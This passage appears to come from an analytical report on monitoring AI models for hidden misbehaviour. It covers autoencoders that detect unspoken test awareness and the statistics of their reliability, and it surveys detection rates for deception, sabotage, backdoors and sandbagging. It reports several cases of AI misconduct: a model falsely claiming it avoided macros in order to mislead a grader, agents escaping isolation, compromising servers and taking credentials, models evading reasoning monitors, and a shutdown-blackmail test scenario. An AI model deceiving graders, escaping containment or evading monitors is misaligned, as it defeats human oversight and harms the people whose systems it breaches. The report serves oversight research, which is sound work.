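Here h is the original activation, z is the description and r(z) is the reconstruction. Leaving important information out of a description makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions, but it doesn't require every detail to be true. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool's description named a source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers therefore trust general themes more than specific details, especially themes that recur across several tokens.

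In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it resorts to blackmail. In a run where it didn't, its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* quotes descriptions of its activations that included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each transcript and generated a description for each token. Another language model then checked the descriptions for signs that Claude recognised a test. The researchers flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed such signs. The checker's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

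The researchers applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven of behaviour and nine of ability. As a control, they used 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. The method flagged two of these, a rate of 4%, which they treat as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test.

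#### What the narrow margin permits

The gap between 4% and 5% is too small to mean much for any one evaluation. Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. If the method flags 6% of an evaluation's transcripts, that evaluation might therefore be no different from ordinary work.

The count of ten evaluations is somewhat better evidence, but how much better depends on the noise floor. Suppose each evaluation also had 50 transcripts, so that exceeding 5% took at least three flags. If the true rate were 4% everywhere, about five of the 16 evaluations would exceed 5% by chance, and ten or more would do so only about 1% of the time. If the true noise floor were 8%, which the control can't rule out, about 12 would exceed 5% by chance, so a count of ten would be no evidence.

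Some individual results are much further from the noise. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% on ordinary claude.ai traffic. Some descriptions named the benchmark.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test. When they pushed its activations towards or away from test awareness, the measured rate moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. These results are good evidence that the method detects something related to test awareness. They support comparisons between evaluations but don't establish how often the model suspected a test, and the researchers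 say the measure isn't calibrated.

The method is even weaker as an alarm on a single transcript. If it flags 6% of test transcripts and 4% of ordinary ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a transcript came from a test by only 1.5. A transcript with a 10% chance of coming from a test would have a 14% chance after a flag. On a million ordinary transcripts, the method would raise 40,000 false alarms. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method seems to have the familiar problem of flagging transcripts that are about tests as if they came from tests.

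The method can also miss awareness that the model states in its reply. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it, apparently because the 50 random tokens rarely included the relevant part of a long reply. If 1% of the tokens in a reply carried the signal, 50 random tokens would include at least one only 39% of the time. Reading more tokens would help, but each description can run to nearly 500 tokens, and a model as large as the original has to write it. At present, the method is more practical for investigating selected transcripts than for screening traffic.

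One such investigation found a clear case of unprompted misbehaviour during the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a programming task without macros, but it used one and added a line to the program stating that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable.

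#### Why test awareness affects the other results

If models recognise the tests used to evaluate monitors, the measured detection rates may not hold in live use. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that models which often think about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This surprised its researchers, who would have expected models to behave better under observation. Tests could therefore overstate or understate how well models behave in live use.

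The problem also seems to be growing. According to the OpenAI system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. That makes internal signals more attractive, but *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* cites earlier work in which researchers trained and prompted models so that internal monitors missed them.

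### Escapes by live agents

The strongest evidence for realism comes from agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environments without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Diario TI adds that they coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials.

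OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident. High-priority alerts normally reach a person within another 15 minutes, so responders would have had more than a day to act.

This result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation. The developers also knew what kind of attack the system had to catch, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the incident. A replay of one known attack can't show how often the system would catch a different one, and the accounts include no figure for the false alarms the same settings would cause on ordinary work.

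In the September case, a model in a live training run used DNS queries, which normally look up the addresses of websites, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

It is much less clear that probes made this detection, because NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't use them in training runs for its most advanced models. If that exception already applied in September, the detection is evidence for transcript monitors instead. In the replay, any of several monitoring layers could have raised the alert, so it can't be credited to the probes either.

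The September case can't provide a detection rate either. People learned about it partly because the monitor caught it, and an escape that every monitor missed wouldn't be counted. OpenAI accepts that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to observe.

Outside evidence may come from agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four independent assessors, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months examining, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

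### The evidence by behaviour

The table gives AUROC where there is no detection rate at a stated false positive rate.

| Behaviour | Signal | Detection rate | False positive rate | Realism of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political falsehoods (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Probes | AUROC at least 0.98, except on the smallest model | Not stated | Unprompted, but only clearly true or false answers |
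| Sabotage by coding agents (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Probes | 25–28 percentage points above a text monitor on the largest Qwen model | 1% of steps, with thresholds set on the test data | Instructed, in simulated tasks |
| Denying a hidden goal to enterprise customers (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Probe | 94% | 2% | Trained in |
| Backdoor with a complex trigger (Keenan and colleagues) | Mahalanobis distance | AUROC 0.554 | Not stated | Trained in, with a harmless rude reply |
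| Underperformance on hacking exercises (Bloom and Cooney) | Probe | 88% | 2% | Instructed, with 17 unsafe cases |
| Underperformance in AISI's past tests (Bloom and Cooney) | Transcript monitor | Unknown; 84% on artificial cases | About 0.44% | Real test runs, with no confirmed cases |
| Unspoken awareness of a test (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Natural-language autoencoder | Unknown, because nobody can observe the model's true belief | About 4% | Unprompted, in evaluations |
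| July escape, replayed (Diario TI) | OpenAI's layered system | One incident, flagged after about 30 minutes | Not stated | Real behaviour, replayed by the company |
| September escape (NDTV Profit) | Probably transcript monitors | One incident, flagged within 15 minutes | Not stated | Live and unprompted |
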